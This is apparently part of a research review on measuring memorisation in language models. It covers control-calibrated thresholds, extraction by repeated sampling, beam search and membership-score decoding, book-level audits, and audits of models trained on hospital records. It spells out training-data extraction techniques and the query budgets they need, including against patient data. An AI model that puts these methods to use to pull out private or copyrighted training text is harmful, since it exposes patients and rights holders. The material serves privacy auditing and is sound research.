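| A | 0.64 | 0 | 1/20 = 5% |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | 2/20 = 10% |
| C | 0.006 | 2 | 3/20 = 15% |

At a target of 10%, K is 2, so the threshold is 0.009 and letters A and B pass. At 5%, the threshold is 0.03 and only A passes. At 1%, K is 0 and no letter can pass, even if the model is certain to produce it, because 19 controls are too few to show that an event is that rare.

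The proof is similar to the one for random canaries. If a tested letter is a non-member drawn in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has a 2/20, or 10%, chance of taking one of the top two. Ties can only lower this chance, because the test counts them against the letter. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or require reference models.

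With 5,000 controls, the lowest false-positive rate that the test can certify is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. An auditor can claim memorisation at that level only if the passage scores higher than every control. At a target of 0.1%, K is 5, so the passage has to score higher than the fifth-highest control.

### What the guarantee covers

As in the audit of medical questions and answers, the guarantee holds only if the controls were not in the training data and resemble the tested passages in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score.

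The certified rate is also an average over non-members, so an accusation about one passage is still open to Zhang and colleagues' objection that an article may just happen to be easy to predict. An auditor can reduce the problem by comparing passages of the same kind, such as standard notices with other standard notices, if there are enough of them.

The rate is also an average over possible sets of controls. One set may contain more predictable passages than another, which changes the threshold. With 5,000 independently drawn controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate lies between 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of possible sets, and it exceeds the target for 44% of sets. An auditor who wants a limit that holds for their own controls with 95% confidence should report 0.18%. The guarantee applies to each passage separately, so a long list of flagged passages needs the corrections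 for multiple testing described earlier.

### Short and long suffixes on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, all in the training data, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long, and the suffix was either 10 or 50 tokens.

Under greedy decoding, the model completed 7.54% of the 10-token suffixes from its training data. It also completed 91 of the 5,000 controls, which gives a certified false-positive rate of 92/5,001, or 1.84%. The same test would therefore produce about 24% of the apparent extraction rate on unseen text. For 50-token suffixes, the model completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but it also completed only one control, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

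After subtracting the floors, the short test still seems to find more memorisation than the long one (5.70 percentage points against 0.70), but the two tests have very different false-positive rates. An auditor can't equalise these rates under greedy decoding, because a passage either matches or doesn't, so there is no threshold to adjust. Cooper and colleagues therefore also computed each suffix's probability under top-k sampling with k = 40, and set a separate probability threshold for each length to give a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

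| Suffix length | Greedy match rate, members | False-positive floor | Probability threshold at 0.1% | Members above threshold, minus 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

As suffix length increased from one to 50 tokens, the greedy match rate fell from 65% to 0.74%, but the share of training passages above the 0.1% threshold rose from about 0.5% to 2.7%. Some unseen 10-token suffixes are so predictable that a training passage needs a probability above 95% to stand out. Almost no unseen 50-token suffix has a probability as high as 1 in 100,000, so a training passage can stand out at a probability far too low for greedy decoding to reproduce it. A developer who reports matches on short suffixes can therefore get a higher match rate that is weaker evidence of memorisation.

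The same method helps to separate memorisation from better prediction when comparing models of different sizes. Larger models complete more training text, but also more unseen text. Cooper and colleagues calibrated the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 separately, this time sampling from the whole vocabulary. At a target of 0.1%, the calibrated rates for 50-token suffixes were 2.74%, 3.68% and 3.70%. Going from 13 to 32 billion parameters made no measurable difference at this strict target, but at a target of 10% the rate rose from 19.8% to 23.2%. These results support Carlini and colleagues' conclusion that larger models memorise more, rather than only predicting better, but the size of the effect depends on the auditor's threshold.

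### Contaminated and mismatched controls

A Wikipedia entry from 2024 can contain older text. Cooper and colleagues found such text in 12 of their 5,000 controls, including the one responsible for the 0.04% floor for 50-token suffixes. Ten of the 12 were among the highest-scoring controls and pushed up the threshold. At the strictest level, 0.02%, removing all 12 raised the calibrated memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. This contamination makes the test more cautious, because it causes the test to miss memorised text rather than flag unseen text.

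Cleaning the controls can introduce the opposite error by setting the threshold too low. An auditor who searches the web for the highest-scoring controls will find earlier copies of some of them only because the wording is formulaic. Removing these takes predictable text out of the controls but leaves similar text among the tested passages. The problem cannot be solved for suffixes of one or two tokens, because almost any continuation that short already exists somewhere. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues left the controls uncleaned when they compared suffix lengths.

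The controls are also newer than the tested passages, as they were in WikiMIA. OLMo 2 may predict entries about 2024 less well than entries about 2022 for reasons unrelated to memorisation. If so, the 1.84% floor for short suffixes is too low, and more than 24% of the matches are false positives. This matters less for exact 50-token matches. The model completed 37 members and one control, so newer subject matter would have to make such matches dozens of times rarer to explain the gap. Cooper and colleagues accept that matching controls to members is always a best effort, and that the certified rate applies to text like the controls. A blind classifier would help show how much the two groups differ.

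### A threshold for each book

An author usually wants to know how much of one particular book a model memorised. A single book provides no population to sample from, and so no false-positive rate to certify. Cooper and colleagues instead compared four books known to be in Llama 3.1's training data with books the same authors published after the training cutoff. They moved a window through each book in small steps, computing the probability of each 50-token suffix given the 50 tokens before it. They set the threshold for each older book at the highest probability in the newer one, rounded up to the next power of ten.

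First they had to remove older text from the controls. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", as well as *The Hunger Games* itself. Because the threshold depends on the single highest score, one famous quotation could raise the threshold close to 1. They used an AI model to search for earlier sources of the highest-scoring passages, and a person checked each passage before removing it.

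These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. The last column counts only text whose probability was at least 100,000 times the threshold.

| Book in the training data | Control by the same author | Threshold | Share of book above it | Share far above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^−21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^−27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
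| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^−24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^−24 | Almost none | – |

The thresholds are less lenient than they look, because a probability of 10^−21 for 50 tokens means an average of about 0.38 per token. The model never predicted 50 tokens in a row better than that in *The Secret of Secrets*, apart from the removed quotations, but it did in more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*. This doesn't show that anyone could get the model to output those passages, since a passage with a probability of 10^−20 would practically never appear in a sample.

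*Killer Instinct*, a 2006 thriller by Joseph Finder, is the most useful check on the method. The book was in the training data, but only one of its windows beat the threshold. If the test were only detecting that older novels are easier to predict than newer ones, this book should also have stood out from its 2025 control. One pair cannot rule out such an effect for the other authors, but it shows that the procedure does not flag every old book.

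The threshold for each book rests on one control, and a different newer book would have a different maximum. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so the maximum and the number of windows are not enough to certify an error rate. The results for the three memorised books do not depend much on the exact threshold, though. Even if the highest threshold, 10^−21, applied to all of them, more than 28% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and not much less than 46% of *The Hunger Games* would still pass. Each model also needs its own thresholds. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, they ranged from 10^−36 to 10^−22.

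A high share also does not show where the model learned the text. Fans and reviewers quote popular novels across the web, and a novel may quote older works.

### Completing text after its removal

Two groups have argued that models can produce text verbatim without having memorised it from a training copy. To test this, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then prompted it with the first 25 tokens of each training document. The model produced the next 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

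The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences, even though its training data no longer contained them word for word. Results were similar for models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. When a much stricter filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the model still completed about 1% of the sequences.

The surviving sequences included standard dictionary-style definitions, citation notices from a study-guide website and family-history pages that differ only in the surname. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a random sample of them and found near-duplicates of every one. Under the strictest filter, the surviving sequences were mostly patterns that a model can simply continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment on a one-billion-parameter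 OLMo 2 model and also found that many of the texts the model could complete before deletion were software licences and other boilerplate.

Liu and colleagues then produced the effect deliberately. They took passages too recent for the models to have seen, including an excerpt from a newspaper article and a company blog post, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. Some copies had random tokens in place of real ones, and others had random capital letters, which change how a model splits words into tokens. No copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. After brief fine-tuning on these copies, many models could complete the original passage. Even a model with half a billion parameters could do so when the copies had lost about half of their tokens. Fine-tuning on short overlapping chunks of the passage worked much less well.

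### When training makes no difference to extraction

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object more generally to treating output as proof of memorisation. A model that can add will give the right answer to a sum it has never seen. They propose measuring memorisation in bits, as the amount by which the target model shortens the description of a text compared with a reference model:

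memorisation(x) = log2 [larger of P(x | target) and P(x | reference)] − log2 P(x | reference)

The suffix of the hospital sentence has a probability of 0.64 under the target and 0.009 under the reference, which gives about 6.2 bits. If the reference predicts the text at least as well as the target, the result is zero.

Small models trained on random strings, where there is nothing to generalise, could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. This limit explains why extraction becomes harder as a training set grows. A model with a billion parameters could hold about 3.6 billion bits, or 36 bits for each of 100 million sequences. Specifying a 32-token suffix at a loss of 3 nats per token takes about 138 bits, so the model cannot store every suffix in full, although it could store some completely and others hardly at all.

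Morris and colleagues then cut web text into 64-token sequences, removed any duplicates this created, and trained models on what remained. With very small training sets, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the sets grew, the extraction rate fell, but not to zero, and settled at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 test sequences outside the training set. They conclude that with a large enough deduplicated dataset, all successful extraction is due to generalisation.

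### Whether near-duplicates explain the results

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates of training text from the sequences it treated as unseen. They count near-duplicates as part of the training set, so they regard completing one as a sign of memorisation rather than a false positive.

The reply is convincing for the exact-deletion experiment, and the best evidence for it comes from Liu and colleagues. They found near-duplicates wherever they looked, and completions fell from 40% to about 1% when the filter removed most partial copies. The filter also deleted about 31% of all the training text, but training on less text is unlikely to account for such a steep drop. The damaged copies are also consistent with the reply, because together they contain nearly all of the original passage.

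The reply is less fair to what Liu and colleagues concluded. They used the near-duplicates to argue that shared runs of tokens are a poor definition of membership, and they report a large overlap between the text that models complete and their training data. They also filtered out near-duplicates, though imperfectly, in the stricter experiments. The 1% that remained, about 1,500 sequences, seem to be mostly false positives of the kind that a matched comparison is meant to catch. Their result also matters to a court that orders a search of a developer's training data, because a search for exact matches, or even for long shared runs, could miss text that the developer had altered and the model had still learned.

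Even if an audit counts every near-duplicate as a member, it still has to establish what the model memorised. When a model completes a family-history page for a surname that it never saw on such a page, it has memorised the template and copied the surname from the prompt. The same can happen with a hospital's standard discharge letter. If the prompt contains a patient's name and the model repeats it in the right place in the suffix, the match is exact but reveals nothing new about the patient. A privacy auditor therefore has to check whether the suffix contains information that is in neither the prompt nor the template.

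Morris and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss. Their training and test sequences came from the same web collection, so they are better matched in date than those in the Wikipedia experiment. Removing identical sequences does not remove near-duplicates, so the models may have completed some test sequences from memory of similar training text. In that case, not all of the matches are due to generalisation. But having a particular sequence in the training set still made almost no difference, on average, to whether the models completed it. By Cooper and colleagues' own rule, equal rates for members and non-members do not support a claim of memorisation.

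The result does not rule out very rare memorisation, because a test set of 10,000 sequences is too small to reveal it. If a model had memorised 1,000 of its ten million training sequences (0.01%), the extraction rate would rise by only one match in 10,000. The result may also not extend to real training sets, because Morris and colleagues removed exact repetition from their training data. Hayes and colleagues found exact repetition to be the largest influence on how much a model retains. Real training sets contain many copies of popular text, and Wikipedia articles are among the most widely copied texts on the web. This repetition may explain why OLMo 2 completed so many more 50-token suffixes from its training data than from the controls.

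## What extraction tests miss, and how many queries extraction takes

The conformal test limits how often an auditor mistakes predictable text for memorised text, but not how often they miss text the model has memorised. The standard extraction test, which makes one greedy attempt and requires an exact match, misses a lot of it. It records a failure even if the model would have produced the passage on the tenth attempt, or if the output differs from the passage by one comma.

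### One attempt and many

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a 50-token suffix that Pythia 12B failed to reproduce under greedy decoding. The first 36 tokens were correct, but the true 37th token was only the second most likely, and the output then drifted away from the original. Every later token of the suffix was the most likely one given the true text before it, so a sample that got the 37th token right would probably get the rest right too. Under top-k sampling, the model produced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%.

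Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts extraction takes. If each independent attempt produces the suffix with probability q, the chance of at least one match in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^n

They call a suffix (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this chance is at least p. Solving for n gives the number of attempts required:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

If each independent attempt has a probability q of 0.01 of producing a suffix, a 95% chance of producing it at least once takes ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 300, attempts. For any small q, it takes about 3/q attempts.

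| Chance per attempt (q) | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 10^−21 | 7 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^21 |

An auditor who can see token probabilities can compute q without sampling. When Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, the results matched the formula. An auditor who sees only generated text has to use the formula to infer q from samples. If a passage doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, they can say with 95% confidence only that q is below about 0.3%. Someone who makes 10,000 attempts might still extract it.

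One match in hundreds of attempts is enough for an attacker who can recognise it. Hayes and colleagues mention phone and credit card numbers, which an attacker can check by other means. A diagnosis is harder to check, so someone who gets 300 different answers about a patient may not know which one is right.

### What repeated sampling adds

Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile, using 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix.

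| Model | Greedy decoding, one attempt | Top-k sampling, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

The last column gives an upper limit on extraction by this method, but it is a poor measure of memorisation because, with unlimited attempts, any suffix with a probability above zero counts, however small. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, Cooper and colleagues found that 10.4% of unseen 50-token suffixes had a probability above zero under top-k sampling.

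Rates at a limited budget are more informative. When text counted as extracted if 500,000 attempts had at least a 90% chance of producing it, Pythia 2.8B's extraction rate was 4.4%, more than three times its greedy rate. On 10,000 unseen emails, the rate was 0.3%. That is not a reliable false-positive rate, because the unseen emails came from a spam-filtering dataset, and Cebere and colleagues' classifiers could separate Enron emails from a dataset of this kind almost perfectly. Still, a difference in content seems unlikely to explain an almost fifteenfold gap.

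The greedy test can overstate how much text can be extracted with few queries. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling needed more than 17 attempts to match the greedy extraction rate when the required chance of producing the suffix was 50%, and more than 169 when it was 99.9%. Greedy decoding reproduces any suffix in which every token is the model's first choice, however narrowly. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 60%, greedy decoding always produces the suffix, but sampling produces it in about eight of every trillion attempts. A greedy audit of a chatbot that samples its replies could therefore report text that users would almost never see, unless they can turn sampling off.

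The decoding rule can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo had the higher rate under sampling, whatever the number of attempts. A developer who used the standard greedy metric to choose the safer model would have picked the one more likely to reveal training data under repeated sampling.

### Changing the prompt

The amount of text in the prompt also affects the result. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested 50,000 random web passages from the Pile on three models trained to follow instructions. They counted a 32-token suffix as exposed if its probability was above about one in nine million, which gives an attacker an even chance of extracting it in about six million attempts. They scored each suffix after its prefix alone, and again with a related or an unrelated document placed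 before the prefix, as happens when a chatbot adds search results to a prompt. These are the numbers of passages exposed in at least one of the three conditions:

| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 318 | 593 | 858 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 131 | 390 | 645 |
| Falcon 7B | 69 | 321 | 617 |

Llama exposes more than four times as many passages as Falcon with the shortest prefix, but only about 1.4 times as many with the longest. Longer prefixes also make unseen text easier to predict, so some of the additional passages they expose may not be memorised.

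Putting a document before the prefix pushed more suffixes below the threshold than above it, but some passages were exposed only with a document there. Nearly all the suffixes that crossed the threshold were already close to it. The effect shrank as the prefix grew. With 32-token prefixes, the median Llama suffix was about 3.5 times less probable after a related document than after an unrelated one, but with 128-token prefixes the difference was about 4%.

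Satvaty and colleagues also tried putting the prefix inside a chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. This substantially lowered the measured memorisation in all three models. If a developer tests a model only through its chat format and then publishes the weights, anyone can prompt the model without the template and may extract more than the audit found.

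An attacker can also combine several kinds of attempt. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2024) counted a passage as extracted if any of several prompt lengths, model sizes or saved training checkpoints produced it. Combining any two of these gave two to three times the extraction rate of the paper's basic set-up. Longer prompts worked better on average, but some passages came out only with a shorter one. Small models also produced some passages that larger models didn't.

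An auditor who reports the best result from several prompts has to test each control passage with the same number of prompts. Extra attempts also raise the best score for unseen text, so a threshold set using controls tested with one prompt would be too low.

### Matches with a few tokens changed

Tests that require an exact match also miss close variants. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 2 70B had about a 78% chance of producing a variant that differed from the original in the spacing after a dash, but its chance of producing the exact text was below 0.1%.

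*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* proposes adding up the probabilities of all suffixes close enough to the original. In its experiments, a suffix is close enough if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. The sum has too many terms to compute directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with at most two substitutions. Sampling avoids listing them, but reliably estimating a total probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

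Beam search, which follows several continuations at once, gives a cheaper answer:

1. From the prefix, build continuations one token at a time, keeping the 20 most probable at each step.
2. Extend each of them with its 40 most probable next tokens. This gives up to 800 candidates, of which the best 20 go on to the next step.
3. At the last step, keep all 800.
4. Add up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix.

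Each probability in the sum is exact, and the search can only leave variants out, so the total is a lower bound. The search takes about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. It works well on memorised text because a highly probable suffix can contain only a few tokens that aren't the model's first choice. Each such token has a probability of at most one half, so a suffix with ten of them has a probability below 0.1%.

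On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the method gave these extraction rates:

| Test | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing edits raised the extraction rate under greedy decoding slightly more than switching to probabilities did, and doing both more than quadrupled it. Rates stayed near zero on 5,000 passages from after the training cutoff, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the extra matches. For Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*, 4,324 suffixes were extractable, many of them overlapping, and 1,606 of these passed only because the test allowed edits.

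Whether a near match should count depends on what the auditor wants to protect. A chapter with a few altered commas is still mostly a copy of the chapter. But a single wrong token in a hospital letter can change 4 March to 5 March, so the match no longer reveals the correct date. A privacy audit could allow edits in the surrounding words but require the sensitive tokens to match exactly.

### Decoding with membership scores

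Greedy decoding also misses the memorised text when a common word is slightly more probable than the memorised one. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, use a membership attack to choose between such words during generation. At each step, their method compares the target model with a small reference model and favours tokens that the target predicts unusually well. In the hospital sentence, the target might give "first" a slightly higher probability than "fourth". If the reference model gives "fourth" a very low probability, the method may still choose "fourth".

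Chen and Shokri tested the method on the last ten tokens of 7,000 training passages from seven sources, including code, Wikipedia and scientific papers. They grouped the passages by how many of the ten tokens were not the model's first choice. These are the averages for Pythia 6.9B:

| Tokens that were not the first choice | Share of passages | Recovered by greedy decoding | Recovered with membership scores |
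|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 0% | 0.2% |

The method recovers some text that greedy decoding cannot produce from the same prefix, but it also loses some that greedy decoding gets right. On these averages, it gains about 0.8% of all passages and loses about 1.4%. An attacker would do better to run both methods than to choose one. An auditor can treat the gains as evidence that one failed greedy attempt doesn't show that a passage is safe.

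Chen and Shokri describe the other 89.5% of passages as partly memorised, but their evidence doesn't establish this. In some of these passages, most of the model's first choices were wrong. Models also predict many tokens of unseen text correctly, so the number of correct first choices doesn't distinguish memorisation from prediction.

### Memorised but out of reach

A more sensitive test can find memorised text that nobody could extract by sampling. The memorisation threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* on Llama 3.1 70B, for example, was 10^−21. At a thousand attempts per second, extracting a suffix with that probability would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

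Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that "extractable memorisation" should meet two conditions:

1. The sequence scores above the threshold set by comparable unseen text.
2. A fixed procedure produces it within a realistic number of queries, with a stated probability of success. The procedure can be sampling or another decoding method of similar cost.

As an illustration, they set the budget at 100,000 samples and the required chance of success at 95%, so a suffix needs a probability of at least 0.003%. The results for *The Da Vinci Code* were:

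| Share of the book | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Above the memorisation threshold | 68.5% | 51.5% |
| Extractable within 100,000 samples | 12.3% | 18.7% |

More than half of the book is therefore memorised but cannot be extracted at this budget. The 51.5% is lower than the 68.5% because beam search gives only a lower bound on the variants' total probability, and it misses much of that total when all the variants are improbable. A complete sum would be at least as large as the probability of the exact text.

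The budget applies to each passage. For one passage, 100,000 attempts is not many. More and colleagues note that in September 2024, OpenAI's lowest paid tier allowed 3,500 queries a minute to GPT-3.5, enough to make 100,000 in about half an hour. Llama's weights are public, so no provider limits the number of queries. Repeating this for thousands of passages would be much more expensive, and because every prompt contains 50 tokens of the real book, it would require someone to have most of the book already.

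Beam search can extract some passages with less effort than sampling. When Cooper and colleagues ran the beam search on *The Da Vinci Code*, the most probable output for each passage was enough to reproduce 6.1% of the book exactly and 13.6% within five edits. Searching all 800 outputs for each passage raised these figures to 10.4% and 17.1%, but someone without a copy of the book would have to work out which output was correct. Some of the recovered text, covering 1.8% of the book exactly and 2.3% within five edits, was too improbable to expect in 100,000 samples. The second condition therefore can't rest on sampling probabilities alone. An auditor who uses them to rule out extraction may miss text that a better search finds with about as much effort as drawing 20 samples.

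Extracting other books takes neither many queries nor a supply of prefixes. In their study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues generated a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the same Llama model, using deterministic decoding and starting with only the first few words of the first chapter.

### What a memorisation rate has to state

The share of *The Da Vinci Code* that counts as memorised by or extracted from a single model ranges from 6.1% to 68.5%, depending on the procedure. Each procedure measures something different, so a developer who reports a "memorisation rate" without the prefix length, decoding method or query budget has not specified what was measured.

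Such a rate can't support a comparison between models. Suppose a developer reports 1% for one model and 0.5% for its successor. The new model may have memorised less, or the developer may have shortened the prefix, added a chat template or allowed fewer attempts. Even with identical settings, the choice of tested text can change the rate. Lemley and Cooper warn against generalising about a model across all its training data, because how much it memorises varies from text to text.

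A low rate from one greedy attempt after a short prefix is particularly weak reassurance, since every experiment above found text that such a test would miss. A high rate is more informative if the rate on comparable unseen text is much lower. But unless the audit states its query budget, a reader can't tell whether an ordinary user could get that text in one attempt or an attacker would need a million.

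A useful report would state the lengths of the prefix and suffix, the decoding rule, how close a match had to be, the number of attempts and the required chance of success. It would also give the match rate on unseen text under the same settings. For exact matches, a developer can also show how the rate changes as the number of attempts rises from one to a million. This takes almost no extra computation, because the formula uses only each suffix's probability.

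## Audits of models trained on patient records and genomes

An auditor can often spot a predictable passage of ordinary text by reading it, but patient histories and genomes are harder to judge this way. Suppose an auditor gives a model a patient's history up to a broken hip, and the model correctly continues it with surgery, painkillers and physiotherapy. The model may have memorised that patient's record, but most people with a broken hip receive much the same care. Similarly, a model may correctly complete a stretch of viral DNA because it learned the sequence from a related virus, or because the stretch only repeats a short pattern.

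### Three tests of one health-record model

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, designed an audit to address this problem. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 49.5 million parameters on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records. They converted each patient's history into a sequence of tokens for diagnoses, drugs, procedures, test results and the time between events. Training ran for 734,000 steps with a batch size of 128, so the model must have seen each patient hundreds of times. That should make memorisation much more likely than in one-epoch pre-training. They tested an early version of the model, the version with the lowest loss on validation patients, and the final version.

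The first test measured reconstruction. For 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients, the model generated tokens 401 to 500 of the history by greedy decoding. Every prompt ended at token 400, but the starting point varied to give the model more or less context. Accuracy rose with context in both groups, so the rise is not evidence of memorisation. In the two later versions, with 320 to 400 tokens of context, accuracy was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for training patients, which is less than one extra correct token per patient.

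The second test asked whether the model would disclose depression. Stibbe and colleagues chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with the diagnosis. The prompt for each was the shortest opening of the history that set the patient apart from everyone else in the training data. Such a prompt identifies the patient but gives few clinical clues, and none of the prompts contained the depression token. The model then wrote 20 continuations of up to 1,000 tokens for each patient. Stibbe and colleagues repeated the test on patients without the diagnosis, matched on prompt length and roughly on length of history. For the lowest-loss version, these are the shares of continuations that contained depression:

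| | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| With a depression diagnosis | 16.4% | 16.8% |
| Without one | 11.0% | 12.0% |

The model produced the diagnosis more often for training patients who had it than for those who did not, as the first column shows. The difference is almost as large for held-out patients, so even these short prompts must contain some clues to depression, and the first column alone is not evidence of a leak. Among patients with the diagnosis, the training group's rate was 0.5 percentage points lower than the held-out group's (95% confidence interval −2.6 to +1.6).

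For the third test, they trained a second model on the same histories, each with a random label, A or B, added at the end. No pattern of care can predict a random label. They then gave the model each history and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two labels.

| Version | AUC, training patients | AUC, held-out patients | Average probability of the correct label, training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
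| Early | 0.512 | 0.503 | 50.1% |
| Lowest loss | 0.549 | 0.500 | 50.4% |
| Final | 0.548 | 0.498 | 50.4% |
| Overfit on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 | 98.5% |

The full-scale model clearly retained something about the labels, since the confidence interval for 0.549 runs only from 0.547 to 0.551, but it retained very little per patient. In the lowest-loss version, 52,840 training patients had a label with a probability above 55%, and that label was correct for 57.8% of them. Only two patients had a label with a probability above 75%, and that label was wrong for one of them.

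### Positive and negative controls

A negative control is a case where memorisation is impossible, such as the held-out patients here, and it shows what score the test gives without memorisation. A positive control is a case where memorisation is certain, and it shows whether the test can detect it. Without a positive control, an auditor who finds little sign of memorisation cannot tell whether the model retained little or the test doesn't work, perhaps because a bug scrambled the labels.

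Stibbe and colleagues' positive control is the overfit model in the last row of the table. It gave the correct label a probability above 75% for 979 of its 1,000 training patients. It also gave one label a probability above 75% for 23,124 of the 28,560 held-out patients, and that label was correct for 49.9% of those 23,124. An auditor who treated confidence as a sign of memorisation would have wrongly flagged most of the held-out patients.

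This control shows that the canary test detects extreme memorisation, but not how weak memorisation can be before the test misses it. Testing models trained on, for example, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 patients would help to find that limit. Stibbe and colleagues also ran the reconstruction test on the overfit model, but report no positive control for the depression test, so its null result has less support than the others.

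### What the null result leaves open

The audit makes it unlikely that the model could reproduce a large share of its training records, but it provides much weaker evidence about small groups of patients. If the model normally got half of the tokens right, reproducing the whole window for just 39 of the 3,000 training patients would produce a gap of 0.65 percentage points. In the depression test, the upper end of the confidence interval is consistent with the model disclosing the diagnosis every time for about six patients in 300.

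Other medical models do have a highly exposed minority of patients. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, trained 200 models on random subsets of each of seven medical datasets and measured how well a membership attack worked on each patient across those models. The attack was almost perfect on some patients, even where its overall success was close to guessing. In emergency-department records from MIMIC-IV, patients insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. These models classify patients, so the finding may not apply to models that generate patient histories. The canary test is some evidence against a highly exposed minority in Stibbe and colleagues' model, since almost no label had a high probability. However, a model might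 retain a rare sequence of operations more easily than an arbitrary label.

The tests also leave out many patients and many attacks. The reconstruction test required histories of at least 500 tokens, but the median history had 337. In about a third of the training patients with depression, the diagnosis first appeared after token 1,000. A model that reproduced such a history perfectly from a short prompt could therefore reach its token limit before the diagnosis. Stibbe and colleagues acknowledge both this and the lack of clinical detail in the prompts. They also point out that the canaries were in a separate model. Its loss and accuracy on clinical tasks were close to the original's, which suggests similar memorisation but doesn't prove it.

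Limited storage may explain why the model reproduced so little of its training data. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 178 million bits, less than one bit for each of its 290 million training tokens. But the labels needed only one bit per patient, so limited storage doesn't explain why the model learned them so poorly.

### Sensitive diagnoses in a public model

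An earlier audit shows how much harder results are to interpret without held-out patients. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) proposed six tests in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* and applied them to EHRMamba2, a publicly available model trained on MIMIC-IV.

The first test compared generated histories with the real histories of about 3,000 training patients and counted related drugs or diagnoses as partial matches. Longer prompts gave closer matches, as in Stibbe and colleagues' audit. The closest matches were among the least revealing, because they were short runs of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results.

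In the second test, Tonekaboni and colleagues removed a sensitive diagnosis from the prompt and checked whether the model would generate it. They flagged a patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the diagnosis.

| Type of diagnosis | AUC from age alone | AUC from the first 50 codes | Patients correctly flagged, 50 codes | Precision, 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.548 | 0.742 | 23 | 41% |
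| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.724 | 202 | 72% |

These figures don't separate training patients from held-out ones, so they could reflect memorisation, medical inference or both. Tonekaboni and colleagues recognise this problem and examine individual cases. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and they accept this as reasonable inference. They count another case as a failure, in which 31% of the continuations for a 48-year-old with a history of falls contained alcohol abuse. But drinking is a common cause of falls, so this could be inference too. Running the same prompts through a model trained without that patient would settle whether it was, but would require another training run.

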